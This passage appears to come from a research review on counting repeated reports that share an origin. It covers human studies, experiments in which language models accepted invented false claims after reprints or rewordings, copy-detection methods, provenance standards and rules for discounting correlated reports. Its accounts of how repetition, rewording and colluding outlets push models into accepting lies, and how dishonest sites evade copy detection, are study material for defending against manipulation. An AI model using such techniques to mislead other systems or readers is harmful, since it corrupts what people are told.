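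The second group was 13 points more confident in the claim than the third, although both had heard from one expert on each side and would have rated it about equally if they had counted experts. The first group, with four favourable experts, was 15 points more confident than the third. Participants were good at picking the cited experts out of a list afterwards, and the result was the same among those who identified every one correctly, so the second group hadn't overlooked the repeated name.

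Participants might have assumed that journalists check an expert's credentials before citing them. Yousif and colleagues therefore ran a version using essays about a Swedish tax policy, written by students who lacked the expertise to check anything. All the favourable essays contained the same six facts, so reading more of them added no information. In another version, participants had to identify the sources before giving their rating. In a third, participants first said whether they would find several articles more believable if each had its own source or if they all shared one. Half chose separate sources, a third saw no difference, and 16% preferred the shared source.

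The table shows how many points each kind of agreement added, compared with reading one article on each side.

| What participants read | Four separate sources | One source cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| Articles on Japan's economy | 15 | 13 |
| Student essays on a tax | 12 | 11 |
| Articles, with sources identified first | 14 | 11 |
| Articles, only participants who had preferred separate sources | 20 | 14 |
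| Articles about a bear at a school | 23 | 4 |

People who had just said that separate sources were more believable still gave a repeated source most of the credit they gave separate ones. But the 6-point gap in that row comes from only 79 people, with a 95% interval of about −3 to 15, so they may have discounted the repetition somewhat.

In one experiment, participants read articles citing students who said that a bear had, or had not, been on their school's campus. Four articles that all relied on the same student were hardly more convincing than a single article. Yousif and colleagues suggest that people count sources properly when anyone present could have seen the event, and less well when the claim requires expert judgement.

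The ratings for Japan's economy may also be more reasonable than they look. They were about 57 with one article on each side, 70 with the repeated expert and 72 with four experts. If we treat them as probabilities, the three extra articles that cited the same expert multiplied the odds by about 1.75, or 1.2 each. That would be fair if journalists were slightly more likely to cite an expert who was right. The three extra experts multiplied the odds by only about 1.9, whereas three independent experts who were each right 60% of the time should have multiplied them by 3.4 and raised the rating to 81. So participants may have given the separate experts too little credit, as well as giving the repeated one too much. (This is a rough calculation, since the scale measured agreement and not probability.)

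In *Getting to the source of the illusion of consensus*, Connor Desai, Xie and Hayes (2022) offer an explanation for the first of these errors. Readers can't be sure that four economists are independent, because all four may have used the same government statistics. In three experiments, people failed to distinguish separate sources from a repeated one when it was unclear whether the separate sources were independent. They found separate sources more convincing when the researchers strongly emphasised their independence. But doubts about independence can't explain why citing one economist four times was more convincing than citing that economist once.

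People also differ in how they count repeated reports. In 2025, Alister and colleagues showed participants invented social media posts that supported a claim by citing either several experts or one expert repeatedly. On average, participants were slightly more confident in the claim when the posts cited several experts, but only 23% showed this difference consistently.

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann asked participants to estimate an unknown number from several reports. The instructions explained exactly how a computer had produced each report, which removed the ambiguity about independence. One report passed on a first signal, and each of the others averaged that signal with a new one. Suppose four surveys put the length of the bridge at 412, 420, 422 and 424 metres. The first website prints 412, and the other three each average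 their own survey with the first one and print 416, 417 and 418. A reader who averages the printed figures gets 415.75 and gives the first survey a weight of 62.5%. Averaging the surveys themselves gives 419.5. The reader could recover the second survey by doubling 416 and subtracting 412, and the others in the same way.

Many participants treated the reports as independent, while others came close to the correct answer. Most had the mathematical skills to solve the problem but approached it the wrong way, and directing their attention to the underlying signals improved their estimates considerably. This suggests that they had not deliberately given repetition extra weight.

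Hugo Mercier and Helena Miton argued in 2019 that earlier studies had conflicted because they used different cues to dependence. They found that people do take dependence into account when the cue is simple and of a kind people would have encountered throughout human evolution. Learning that everyone heard about a bear from one student is probably such a cue, whereas learning that three websites each averaged their own survey with the same fourth survey is much less familiar.

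Pages that rely on the same source may not help readers notice the repetition. A 2018 study by Harvey and colleagues, cited by Yousif and colleagues, found that over 80% of the blogs denying climate change that it examined relied on one person's claims about polar bears. Someone who read ten of those blogs would have had to compare their sources to discover this.

### Reprints shown to language models

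Metales and colleagues tested whether language models count reprints as separate evidence. They gave four models short reports that made a claim about an invented person, such as the person's birthplace, and asked whether the claim was true or false. The reports carried the names of invented news outlets. Without a report, the models accepted at most 1% of the false claims.

Half of the claims about invented people were true in the researchers' fictional world and half were lies. The models had no way to tell them apart and accepted both at nearly the same rates. It is often reasonable to believe a news report about a stranger, so accepting a lie was not in itself a mistake, but accepting many more claims after three identical reprints than after one report would be.

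The table shows the share of 80 lies that each model accepted. In the last column, the prompt included a note that the reports were all reprints of one wire story and should count as one source.

| Model | One report | Three reprints | Three reprints from one outlet | Three different wordings | Three reprints with the note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 6% | 71% | 0% | 34% | 74% |
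| phi4 (14B) | 21% | 90% | 62% | 97% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 61% | 100% | 0% |

The two smaller models, Llama 3.2 and phi4, accepted far more lies when shown reprints. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted almost every report, which left little room for an increase. The rise for Gemini 2.5 Pro could be due to chance, since it accepted 22 more lies with reprints but rejected 12 that it had accepted before.

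Llama 3.2, one of the smaller models, accepted none of the lies when all three reprints came from the same outlet, so its earlier increase depended on seeing different names. For phi4, another smaller model, both the repetition and the variety of names mattered. When the identical reports appeared under the names Reuters, AP and BBC News, acceptance fell from 90% to 55% for phi4 and from 76% to 50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Metales and colleagues note that identical text from three rival organisations may look suspicious.

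Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted every lie when the three reports were worded differently. A model that discounts reports only when their wording is identical will miss copies that have been reworded.

More copies did not always make the models more likely to accept a lie. With ten reprints, acceptance dropped to 44% for Llama 3.2 and 50% for phi4. To test whether the longer prompt was responsible, the researchers placed three reprints among seven reports about other claims. Llama 3.2 then accepted only 40% of the lies, so prompt length may explain its drop, but phi4 accepted 93%. Phi4's rate dropped partly because some of its answers hit the length limit before reaching a verdict. Without those answers, it accepted 61% of the lies after ten reprints.

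The note about the wire story had no significant effect on Llama 3.2 or phi4, but it reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance too much. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had counted the three reprints as one report, it would have accepted about 64% of the lies, the same share as after a single report. With the note, it accepted none of the lies and none of the true claims about invented people. A table that listed the same wire story as the source of each report had almost the same effect, reducing acceptance to 1%. Gemini 2.5 Pro seems to have treated any mention of a shared source as a warning about the claim. A false note that the reprints were independent did not significantly increase acceptance in any model.

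However, the choice of answers exaggerated this reaction. In a second test, the models could also answer "Unsure". After a single report, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 11% of the lies and answered "Unsure" to the rest. With the note, it answered "Unsure" to all of them. This difference is small, so the note brought the model fairly close to counting the reports once. Without the note, three reprints raised its acceptance from 11% to 59%, a larger effect than the first test had suggested.

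Repetition had less influence when claims contradicted what the models had already learned. Metales and colleagues also tested false claims about real facts, and three reprints raised acceptance of these from 7% to 24% for phi4 and from 6% to 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models also rarely accepted legitimate updates to facts they had already learned. Three reprints raised acceptance of these updates from 5% to 20% for phi4 and from 6% to 11% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

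All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and two of them are small, so these rates may not apply to the newest models.

### Repetition against credibility

The models in that experiment had little reason to prefer one invented outlet to another. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested what happens when a credible source disagrees with a less credible one that repeats itself. They gave 13 open models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, pairs of small tables that disagreed about a fictional person, building or event. Each table named an invented source, and the models had to choose between the two answers.

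When each side had one table, the models as a group preferred government agencies to newspapers, and both to private individuals and social media accounts. All 13 also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

Schuster and colleagues then tested whether the models favoured a government agency or social media accounts under three conditions. When the same account's table appeared twice, the models' preference shifted towards the account by an average of 30 percentage points, and all 13 now favoured it over the government. When two different accounts each had a table, the shift was 34 points. But when one table named both accounts as its sources, the shift was only 6 points, and the models continued to favour the government. The number of times the models read the table therefore mattered much more than the number of accounts supporting it.

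Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess each source's credibility and not to let repetition alone influence them. This reduced the effect of repetition but usually did not restore the original preference. They got better results by training the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model to give the same answers whether or not a table appeared twice, and also telling it to consider credibility. In conflicts between a government agency and a social media account, the effect of repetition fell from 33 points to 7, even though the training examples had included only newspapers and individuals. Deleting the second copy would also have worked in this experiment, as they acknowledge, but copies on the web are rarely so easy to identify.

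### Rewordings against different documents

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, compared how repeated and varied evidence affect language models' answers. The study used contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether nuclear power counts as renewable, and web passages supporting each answer. Four models first answered without passages. Naphade then added up to ten passages that opposed the model's answer and recorded whether the answer changed. The passages came from different pages in one condition and were all machine rewordings of a single passage in the other.

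Rewordings changed 70–77% of the answers, depending on the model, while different passages changed 63–68%. But when a model changed its answer, it took fewer different passages (1.3–1.5 on average) than rewordings (1.7–2.2). In Llama 3.1 70B, the model Naphade examined most closely, one or two different passages were more persuasive than the same number of rewordings, but rewordings became more persuasive as the number grew.

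These results do not establish that the models prefer repetition to independent evidence. Naphade used different web pages but did not check whether they were independent, and some may contain text copied from others. The collection also averaged fewer than five passages on each side of a question, so the experiment may have run out of different passages for some questions, whereas a model can produce as many rewordings as an experimenter wants. Even so, it would be a problem if rewordings had close to the same influence as different passages, because ten rewordings contain no more evidence than the passage they came from.

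The models changed their answers less often when they started with one passage on each side, and the advantage of rewordings shrank. In Llama 3.1 70B, different passages now had more influence than rewordings, although rewordings remained stronger in some tests of smaller models. An agent that has found one of the two pages giving 421 metres may therefore be less influenced by the thirty that give 412.

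The models were also bad at identifying which documents had influenced their answers, so users can't put much trust in a model's own account. Naphade asked Llama 3.1 70B which document would change its answer most if removed, then tested this by removing each document in turn. The model was right 26% of the time, compared with about 11% for guessing, since the average question had about nine documents.

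Repetition seems to matter much less when no document contradicts the answer. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and Koopman (2026) had four small models answer questions about fictional events from one to five documents. With one document, the models answered 53–73% of the questions correctly. Five exact copies produced almost the same result (53–72%), and so did five rewordings (57–72%). Five documents of different kinds, such as a news article, a blog post and an encyclopedia entry, raised the share to 77–88%.

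This experiment tested whether models could find an answer, while Schuster and colleagues tested which of two answers they would choose. A second copy doesn't make a fact easier to find, but it can make a model more likely to choose that fact over a conflicting one. The different kinds of documents helped because they presented the fact in different ways. They were not independent evidence for it, since the events were invented and all the documents came from one synthetic dataset. A system designer who wants more correct answers may therefore have good reason to favour varied documents, but variety can't show how many separate sources they came from.

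### Recognising a shared origin without using it

A medical trial often leads to several papers, with a main report followed by analyses of particular groups of patients or of longer-term results. Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026), in *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, tested whether language models count such papers as separate trials. In one test, about the migraine-prevention drug erenumab, the researchers first gave the models the main report of a trial called STRIVE. They then offered two more papers, a later analysis of STRIVE and the main report of a separate trial called ARISE.

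When GPT-5.5 had to choose which paper added independent evidence, it chose the ARISE report in 10 of 10 calls, whichever paper came first. In 5 separate calls, it read the STRIVE report with the later STRIVE analysis and assessed the claim that erenumab works. It wrongly marked the later analysis as independent corroboration all 5 times. The results were identical for an asthma drug and a class of kidney disease drugs. GPT-5.5 did not make this mistake when the added paper was an exact repeat of the first.

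The two tasks had different instructions, which may explain part of the gap. The first prompt stated that a later paper from the same trial is not independent. The second did not define independence, so GPT-5.5 may have used the term more loosely. In the kidney disease case, GPT-5.5 stopped making the mistake after Krishna and colleagues added a general rule that papers from one trial can provide more detail but not independent corroboration.

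An instruction to group papers by trial had a similar effect. Krishna and colleagues tested it on two other sets of papers, about treatments for HIV and lung cancer. Without the instruction, GPT-5.5 counted the second paper from the same trial as independent in 4 of 5 calls for each set. With it, GPT-5.5 never did so in 5 calls for each set, and it still credited the separate trials every time. Unlike Gemini 2.5 Pro when given the note about the wire story, GPT-5.5 discounted the repeated source without also discounting the independent one. Two much smaller models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 4B, still made the mistake in every call.

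These results cover only a few sets of papers. Calling a model five times with the same prompt shows how consistently it responds, but doesn't add medical cases. The grouping prompt also included trial identifiers and told the model to use them, whereas a typical web page has no identifier showing which survey or interview it came from. Krishna and colleagues measured whether the model labelled a paper as independent, which may not show how much the paper raised the model's confidence in the drug.

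Models can also fail to discount a source for other flaws, even when they can detect those flaws. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, a workplace discussion in which four sources gave conflicting estimates. One source supported its figure with an impossible statistic, such as a margin of error far too small for its sample. When the models reviewed that source alone, all six identified the impossible margin at least 95% of the time. In the discussion, however, impossible statistics raised the source's influence about 74% as much as valid ones did. Telling the models to check the numbers sometimes reduced their trust in impossible statistics, but it then reduced their trust in valid ones too.

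Participants in a study by Yousif and colleagues showed a similar gap between knowing a rule and applying it. They said that separate sources were more believable, but then gave a repeated source most of the credit they gave separate ones. People and models may fail for different reasons, so a fix that works for one may not work for the other.

### From prepared texts to live search

In nearly all these experiments, people and models responded readily to visible features of the texts, such as the number of articles or the variety of outlets. They were more likely to consider a shared origin when the task drew attention to it. But the researchers varied only a few things in the texts. Many of the people, outlets and events were invented, the passages were short, and some tests allowed only two answers. These choices helped isolate the effect of repetition but removed information that readers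 normally use to judge a source, such as its past record.

Copying can be easier or harder to notice on real web pages than in the experiments. A news article may credit an agency or link to an earlier story, and its date may show that it came later. But a page can also copy a figure without crediting the source. So we can't tell from the experiments whether readers count repeated reports better or worse on the web.

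These studies also leave out the search itself. The models read texts that researchers had chosen, whereas a search agent may never see the true passage because copies crowd it out, as in the experiment by Yang and colleagues. Even an agent that counted perfectly would be misled if all the pages it found came from the same origin and none cited it.

An agent that can search may be able to trace a claim to its source, as Claude did with the Russian reports about a Ukrainian village. A single answer can't show how often models do this without being asked to.

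A direct test could give an agent that searches the live web three kinds of questions. The web would contain one page based on one survey for the first kind, five pages based on the same survey for the second, and five pages based on five surveys for the third. The researchers would record which pages the agent opened and how confident it was in its answer. If the agent counted surveys rather than pages, its confidence would be about the same for the first two kinds and higher for the third. The test would need two versions, one in which every page named its survey and another in which the name appeared only on a linked page, because an agent that counts surveys correctly may still not open the link.

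## Detecting that reports have a common origin

An agent searching for a bridge's length can tell that several pages share an origin if they name the same survey. Most pages name no source, so the agent has to infer who copied whom from the figures and wording. Some uncertainty about who copied whom remains whatever method the agent uses.

### What the reports alone cannot show

Bara proves this with two reports that agree. Suppose again that 412 and 421 metres are equally likely, and that two pages with reliability 0.7 both give 412. The probability that 412 is right is then 0.70 if one page copied the other and about 0.845 if the pages are independent.

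Now take any rule that turns the reports into a probability. It receives the same input in both cases, so it must give the same output, but the correct outputs are 0.145 apart. An output halfway between them is off by about 0.072 in both cases, and any other output is further off in one of them. Choosing the output at random doesn't help, because the average errors in the two cases still add up to at least 0.145. For two reports with reliability *p*, the unavoidable error is:

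smallest possible error = *p*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1) / (2[*p*² + (1 − *p*)²])

When two reports agree and a rule can't tell whether one is a copy, the unavoidable error in its probability estimate never exceeds about 0.075, but the error grows with more reports. Suppose ten pages give the figure 412. The probability that the figure is right is 0.70 if nine of the pages are copies and 0.9998 if all ten are independent, so a rule that can't distinguish the two cases must be off by about 0.15 or more in one of them.

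If half of all such pairs involve copying, 412 is right in about 75% of the cases where both pages give it. A reader who always answers 0.75 will still be right on average, but will be too confident about copied figures and not confident enough about independently confirmed ones. To do better, the reader needs some sign of copying. The reports in the proof contain only a figure, but real pages also contain sentences, names and mistakes. Bara accepts that similar wording can be evidence of a shared origin, but such similarity can't settle the question in general.

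Bara also tested a method that treats similarly worded reports as one. In each of 200 cases, a language model made four estimates of an invented company's revenue, either all from one memo or each from a different memo. A program then attached a prewritten explanation to each estimate, with either similar or dissimilar wording across the four. The method grouped the explanations by similarity to infer the number of memos. Switching from similar to dissimilar wording raised the average number of groups by 1.425, while switching from one memo to four raised it by only 0.040, an increase that could easily be due to chance.

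The method counts two explanations as one if their similarity reaches an adjustable threshold. At every threshold, it either merged at least 84% of the similarly worded pairs from different memos or separated at least 84% of the differently worded pairs from the same memo. This was almost inevitable, because the program attached the explanations without reading the memos or the estimates, so the wording gave no information about an estimate's origin. The test shows how badly the method fails when wording and origin are unrelated, but not how often they are unrelated.

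### Copying revealed by shared mistakes

Shared mistakes are often better evidence of copying than shared wording. Simkin and Roychowdhury used repeated misprints to estimate how many authors had copied a reference. In *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava used a similar idea to compare websites that answer many of the same questions. Two accurate sites agree on most answers even if neither copied the other, but independent sites rarely make the same mistake.

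Suppose two sites list the lengths of many bridges. Each site gets 20% of them wrong, and every bridge has 100 equally likely wrong lengths. If the sites are independent, they both give the right length with probability 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64, and the same wrong length with probability 0.2 × 0.2/100, or 0.0004. If one site copies 80% of its lengths from the other, these probabilities become 0.768 and 0.16. Copying therefore makes a shared right answer 1.2 times as probable and a shared mistake 400 times as probable.

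| What the two sites give for one bridge | Factor for the odds of copying |
|---|---|
| The same right length | 1.2 |
| The same wrong length, one of 100 equally likely | 400 |
| The same wrong length, which half of all mistaken sites give | 8.2 |
| Different lengths | 0.2 |

Suppose two sites each list the lengths of ten bridges, and that before comparing them we think there is a 20% chance that one copied from the other. They agree on nine lengths and differ on one. If all nine shared lengths are right, the probability of copying rises only to about 21%. If one of the nine is a rare mistake, the probability rises to 99%.

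The third row of the table shows why the kind of mistake matters. If half of the sites that get a bridge wrong swap the same two digits, two sites can easily make that mistake independently. Dong and colleagues extend their method to treat a frequent mistake as weaker evidence of copying than a rare one.

The calculation requires knowing which answers are wrong, which is usually what the reader is trying to find out. Dong and colleagues therefore estimate both together. Their program estimates who copied whom, takes a vote in which likely copies count for less, and then uses the winning answers to re-estimate the copying. In their example, five sites list the employers of five researchers, and two of the sites copied from a third that was often wrong. A majority vote gives the wrong employer for three researchers. In its first round, the program gives a probability of 0.87 that there was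 copying between the two independent sites, because they agree about three researchers. Once the vote indicates that those three answers are right, the probability falls to 0.18, while the probabilities for the real copiers stay above 0.95. The new vote is right about four researchers, and giving more weight to sites with better records corrects the fifth.

Accuracy can also indicate which site copied the other. If two sites give the same lengths for fifty bridges, nearly all of them correct, and one site is usually wrong about other bridges, that site is probably the copier.

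Dong and colleagues tested the method on 877 online bookshops, which often disagreed about who had written a book. They checked the results for 100 books against the names on the covers. A majority vote found the right authors for 71% of the books. Allowing for copying raised this to 83%, and allowing for each shop's accuracy and for similar spellings as well raised it to 89%. Nobody knew which shops had copied, so the test doesn't show whether the method identified the copiers correctly.

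The bookshops also show how popularity can mislead. The program estimated that ten shops had each supplied data to more than ten others. These ten averaged 460 books each, compared with 28 for all shops, but a majority vote among them gave the right authors for only 58% of the books.

Someone who knows how the method works can evade it. In a simulation, Dong and colleagues added dishonest sites to 25 ordinary ones, 20 of which were copiers. Even 1,000 dishonest sites could not get the method to accept one false answer if they also copied everything else from each other. But six were enough if they copied only half of their other answers and chose the rest at random, because they then looked independent. Four were enough if the site they copied from was right about everything else and they copied 80% of its other answers. Getting five false answers accepted that way took more than 700 sites,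 because each additional shared falsehood made the copying easier to detect.

The method also needs sites that answer many of the same questions. A single page about one bridge gives it almost nothing to compare.

### The same mistake without copying

Two language models can make the same rare mistake even if neither has read the other's output. *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) examined code that models wrote in the programming language Rust for references to components that don't exist. In 55% of the cases involving modules (named units of code), more than one model had invented the same name. Models could invent an almost unlimited number of names, so a method that assumed independent mistakes would count these matches as evidence of copying. The study suggests that gaps in their training data confused different models in similar ways.

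Models from different companies also share mistakes about science. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult questions and found six that all four got wrong. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model chose the same wrong answer, both tended to repeat it when asked again. The sample is too small to establish how often this happens. In one of Kim and colleagues' larger samples, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. If that rate applied to two model-written pages in the bridge example, a shared mistake about the length would multiply the odds of copying by about 7 instead of 400. The factor would be even lower if the models also tended to fail on the same questions.

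People who want to correct an error have the most reason to find out whether one page copied it from another or two models both learned it in training, because correcting the copied page won't change what the models have already learned.

Very high rates of shared mistakes can also reveal that two models are related. Kim and colleagues found that two of Meta's Llama models, one built on the other, gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. For a model from Google and one from the company Writer, the figure was 99.87%, and both were wrong on about 22% of all questions. The researchers knew of no public statement that these two models were related, but such a high rate is hard to explain without a common origin.

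### Near-copies in the news

Programs that look for copied articles usually compare wording. Metales and colleagues used a standard method on their sample of 200,000 news articles. It lists every run of five consecutive words in each article, then divides the number of runs two articles share by the number of different runs in the two together. The result is called Jaccard similarity. A 200-word article with no repeated phrases has 196 runs. If a newspaper cuts the last 60 words, 136 runs remain, so the similarity is 136/196, or 0.69. If someone instead changes every fifth word, the two versions share no runs and the similarity is 0.

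Comparing every pair of articles would take about 20 billion comparisons. MinHash makes each one much faster by assigning a pseudo-random number to every run of words and keeping only the smallest number in each article. The smallest number in the two articles together is equally likely to belong to any of their runs, and both articles contain it only if it belongs to a run they share. The chance that their smallest numbers match therefore equals their Jaccard similarity. The program repeats this with 64 sets of numbers and counts the matches. *Reducing Redundancy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Through Chunk Filtering* (Berdyugina, Cohen and Rioual, 2026) describes locality-sensitive hashing, which finds likely matches without comparing every pair.

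Metales and colleagues counted two articles as near-copies if their similarity was at least 0.6. By this measure, 18.9% of articles had a near-copy at another outlet. The share doesn't depend much on the threshold, since it was 19.9% at 0.5 and 17.4% at 0.7. The false alarms all came from text that appears on many pages. When the researchers removed lines that occurred in 20 or more articles, 116 of the 119 remaining matches in their labelled sample were genuine, and the share of articles with a near-copy stayed the same.

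To find out what the program missed, they made their own copies of 200 articles. They edited one set as newspapers edit agency stories, removing the agency's credit and the first line and cutting the last 30%. The program caught 92% of these. Then three language models reworded the same articles, with instructions to keep every fact, name and number. The program caught none of the 600 rewrites. So the 18.9% measures only copying that leaves most of the wording intact, and the program would miss articles that a model had reworded.

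Programs that remove only exact duplicates catch even less, and the amount varies by collection. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Schelpe, 2026) reports that exact duplicates made up 0.16% of the text in a large set of search benchmarks, but 24% in a small collection that included successive versions of the same documents.

### Counting new names and figures

A model that rewords an article usually keeps its names, dates and figures. A reporter who covers the same event separately tends to add new ones, such as another witness or a different estimate of the damage. Metales and colleagues therefore measured how much of this material in a later report was missing from an earlier one:

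novelty = new names, figures and quotations / all names, figures and quotations in the later report

They classed the later report as a copy if its novelty was below 0.4. This test caught 91% of the articles that the model phi4 had reworded, 90% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's and 81% of Llama 3.2's. It wrongly flagged one of 100 pairs that two of the researchers had separately judged to be independent reports of the same event. When they told phi4 to add a few invented names, numbers or quotations to each rewrite, the test still caught 74%.

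The test did much worse on ordinary journalism. In 63 pairs, both reports relied on the same source, for example because a reporter had rewritten an agency story or a press release. The test caught only 11 (17%), because reporters usually add names and figures of their own. Comparing runs of five words worked better on these pairs, since some reporters keep long passages from the original. A program that uses both tests will catch more copies but still miss many stories that share a source.

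The test also ignores what a report says about the people and things it names. "The minister confirmed the closure" and "the minister denied the closure" contain the same names, so a report that contradicts an earlier one can look like a copy of it.

Short pages are a particular problem. Suppose a second surveyor measures the bridge, also gets 412 metres, and publishes only the bridge's name and length. That page has a novelty of 0, as a copy would. Bara's proof covers this case, in which a copy and an independent confirmation contain the same information.

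### A trial on 15,084 articles

Metales and colleagues then tested whether these methods could protect a language model that keeps learning from the news. They inserted true and false claims into 15,084 real or reworded news articles. Two models, phi4 and Llama 3.2, judged which claims the learning model should accept. Each judge saw either all the reports of a claim or only one report from each group of detected copies.

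The false claims came in four forms. In three, the claim started in one article and spread through at least ten copies, which were reprints, rewrites, or rewrites with invented details. In the fourth, two outlets agreed on a false claim and published it in separately written articles. The table shows the share of claims that each judge accepted.

| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per group | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per group |
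|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False, rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| False, rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| False, two colluding outlets | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

Both judges accepted far fewer false claims after copies were removed, except where the outlets had colluded. The share of true claims accepted fell only slightly for phi4 but by 10 percentage points for Llama 3.2, because repetition had also led Llama 3.2 to accept true claims.

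The result for reprints is partly circular, since the researchers had found those groups of reprints with the program they were testing. The results for rewrites don't have this problem. Comparing runs of words linked none of the 10,260 rewrites to their originals. With the novelty test added, the program linked 99% of the plain rewrites and 88% of those with invented details. It wrongly merged only 1.2% of the independent reports of true claims.

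Even a few missed copies can matter, because each looks like a new source. If a test catches each copy with probability 0.91 and its misses are independent, at least one of ten copies gets through 61% of the time. In practice, the misses were concentrated in a few articles. The researchers made ten rewrites of each of 20 articles, and the test missed 6% of the rewrites overall. If those misses had been independent, at least one copy would have got through for 46% of the articles, but one did for only 15%. The test seems to nearly always recognise rewrites of some articles but to have trouble with others however a model rewords them. The researchers used the same 20 sets of rewrites for all the false claims, so the results could differ for other articles.

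The judges also read only the outlet's name and the sentence containing the claim. A judge that read the full articles might notice an agency credit, or might find a rewrite more convincing because of its invented details.

The methods failed against collusion because neither outlet had copied the other. A rule that accepted any claim backed by two separate groups of reports would have accepted 99% of these false claims. Metales and colleagues suggest looking beyond the text, at agency credits, who owns each outlet and when each article appeared. An ownership register might show that two outlets belong to the same company, but it wouldn't reveal a private agreement between two owners.

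### Records of where a report came from

Authors and software can also record a report's origin when they create the report, so that nobody has to infer it later. In medicine, researchers register a clinical trial in a public database, which gives it a number that later papers about the trial can quote. Many leading medical journals require registration. Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence, tells its reviewers to link all the reports of one study and treat the study as the unit of evidence. If a paper gives no trial number, reviewers can compare the authors, locations, dates and numbers of participants. The instructions that led GPT-5.5 to group papers by trial also relied on trial identifiers. Nobody issues such numbers for bridge surveys or most other facts on the web.

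*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes C2PA, an open standard for photographs and other media published by the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A camera, editing program or image generator attaches a manifest to a file. The manifest contains statements about the file's origin, any edits and any use of AI. The software signs the manifest with a secret key and ties the manifest to that file. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and the check fails if someone has changed the manifest since it was signed.

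According to *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026), the standard guarantees only that software can detect tampering with the manifest and with certain parts of the file. Someone could change the other parts without the check failing. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) emphasises that a valid manifest does not prove that the content is true, because the manifest's value depends on how far the reader trusts whoever signed it. A signed photograph of a survey chart might establish which camera took it and when, but not whether the surveyor measured the bridge correctly.

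Adoption of the standard is growing but uneven. In October 2023, Leica sold the first consumer camera with it built in. *Dream machine* (2026) lists support in professional cameras from Sony, Nikon and Canon and in Adobe's photo and video software, with partial support in several other video editors. According to *AI Watermarking* (2026), Meta and OpenAI have said they intend to add such records to the images their systems generate, and Google has said it will use them to identify AI-generated images in search results.

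These records are easy to lose. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that screenshots, format conversions and most upload methods remove the manifest. Many genuine files therefore have no manifest, and a reader can infer almost nothing from its absence. If a travel site takes the bridge's length from a signed photograph and types it into a new page, that page won't carry the record.

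A watermark is a mark in the content itself, often hidden when the content is AI-generated. A text generator can create one by choosing some words slightly more often, in a pattern that a detector can recognise. *AI Watermarking* reports that Google's SynthID watermarks cover text, images and audio. But a watermark identifies the tool that produced a text, not the evidence behind it. If fifty surveyors each used the same model to write up their own measurement, all their pages would have the same watermark. Rewrites of a single travel page by different models might have different watermarks or none.

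Even an honest record of who read what can miss common causes. Bara points out that two separate datasets may describe the same people, and that two documents may both depend on a source that neither record mentions. A full record of a machine-written page would also need to include what the model learned about the subject in training, which nobody can currently list.

Records can also be false. If readers give more weight to independent reports, a site that copies has a reason to hide the copying, and a group of sites has a reason to invent separate origins. Signatures don't prevent this, because people can sign false statements about their sources. According to Bara, nobody has yet designed a general system in which no participant gains by lying about where a report came from.

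A journalist may have good reason to keep sources secret but still want to prove that two reports came from different people. Bara suggests that cryptography could make this possible. Each reporter would commit to a hidden list of sources and then prove, without revealing the names, that the two lists don't overlap. The proof would cover only the names on the lists, so it would not show whether sources on different lists had heard the story from the same colleague.

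## How much weight to give reports with a common origin

An agent that has traced every page about the bridge to its origin still has to decide how much each page should count. A count-once rule, which treats all reports from one origin as a single report, avoids counting copies as separate evidence. But it ignores whatever the later reports add, such as a second person's reading of a faded chart.

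### Four ways to count

Shao and colleagues compared such rules in a model of yes-or-no reports simple enough for a program to calculate the correct probabilities. Each question has two sources with three reports each, and every report has a 65% chance of being right. Only the correlation between reports from the same source varies, from 0, where the source is always right and the errors in its reports are independent, like those of three people misreading an accurate chart, to 1, where the reports are exact copies.

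The table shows how many independent reports would carry the same weight as three agreeing reports from one source. The last column gives the probability that the three reports are right if both answers were equally likely beforehand.

| Correlation | Worth of three agreeing reports | Added by the second | Added by the third | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.87 |
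| 0.3 | 1.702 | 0.527 | 0.176 | 0.74 |
| 0.6 | 1.274 | 0.243 | 0.031 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 |

If the three reports split two to one, they are worth exactly one report for the majority's answer, at any correlation below 1. (Exact copies never split.)

The next table shows how far each rule's probability typically is from the correct one, in percentage points. The figures are square roots of the average squared errors that Shao and colleagues give, except in the row for the correlation discount. That row comes from applying the earlier formula for the effective number of sources to their model, so each of three reports with correlation *r* counts as 1/(1 + 2*r*) of a report.

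| Rule | Correlation 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count every report | 0 | 10 | 14 | 17 |
| Count each source's earliest report | 21 | 15 | 11 | 0 |
| Count each source's majority once | 14 | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Discount by the correlation | 0 | 4 | 5 | 0 |

Counting every report is exactly right when the reports err separately and worst when they are copies, while the reverse is true of counting only the earliest report from each source. Taking the majority within each source also gives the source one vote, but its errors are smaller than those from counting only the earliest. When a source's reports split two to one, the earliest is in the minority a third of the time.

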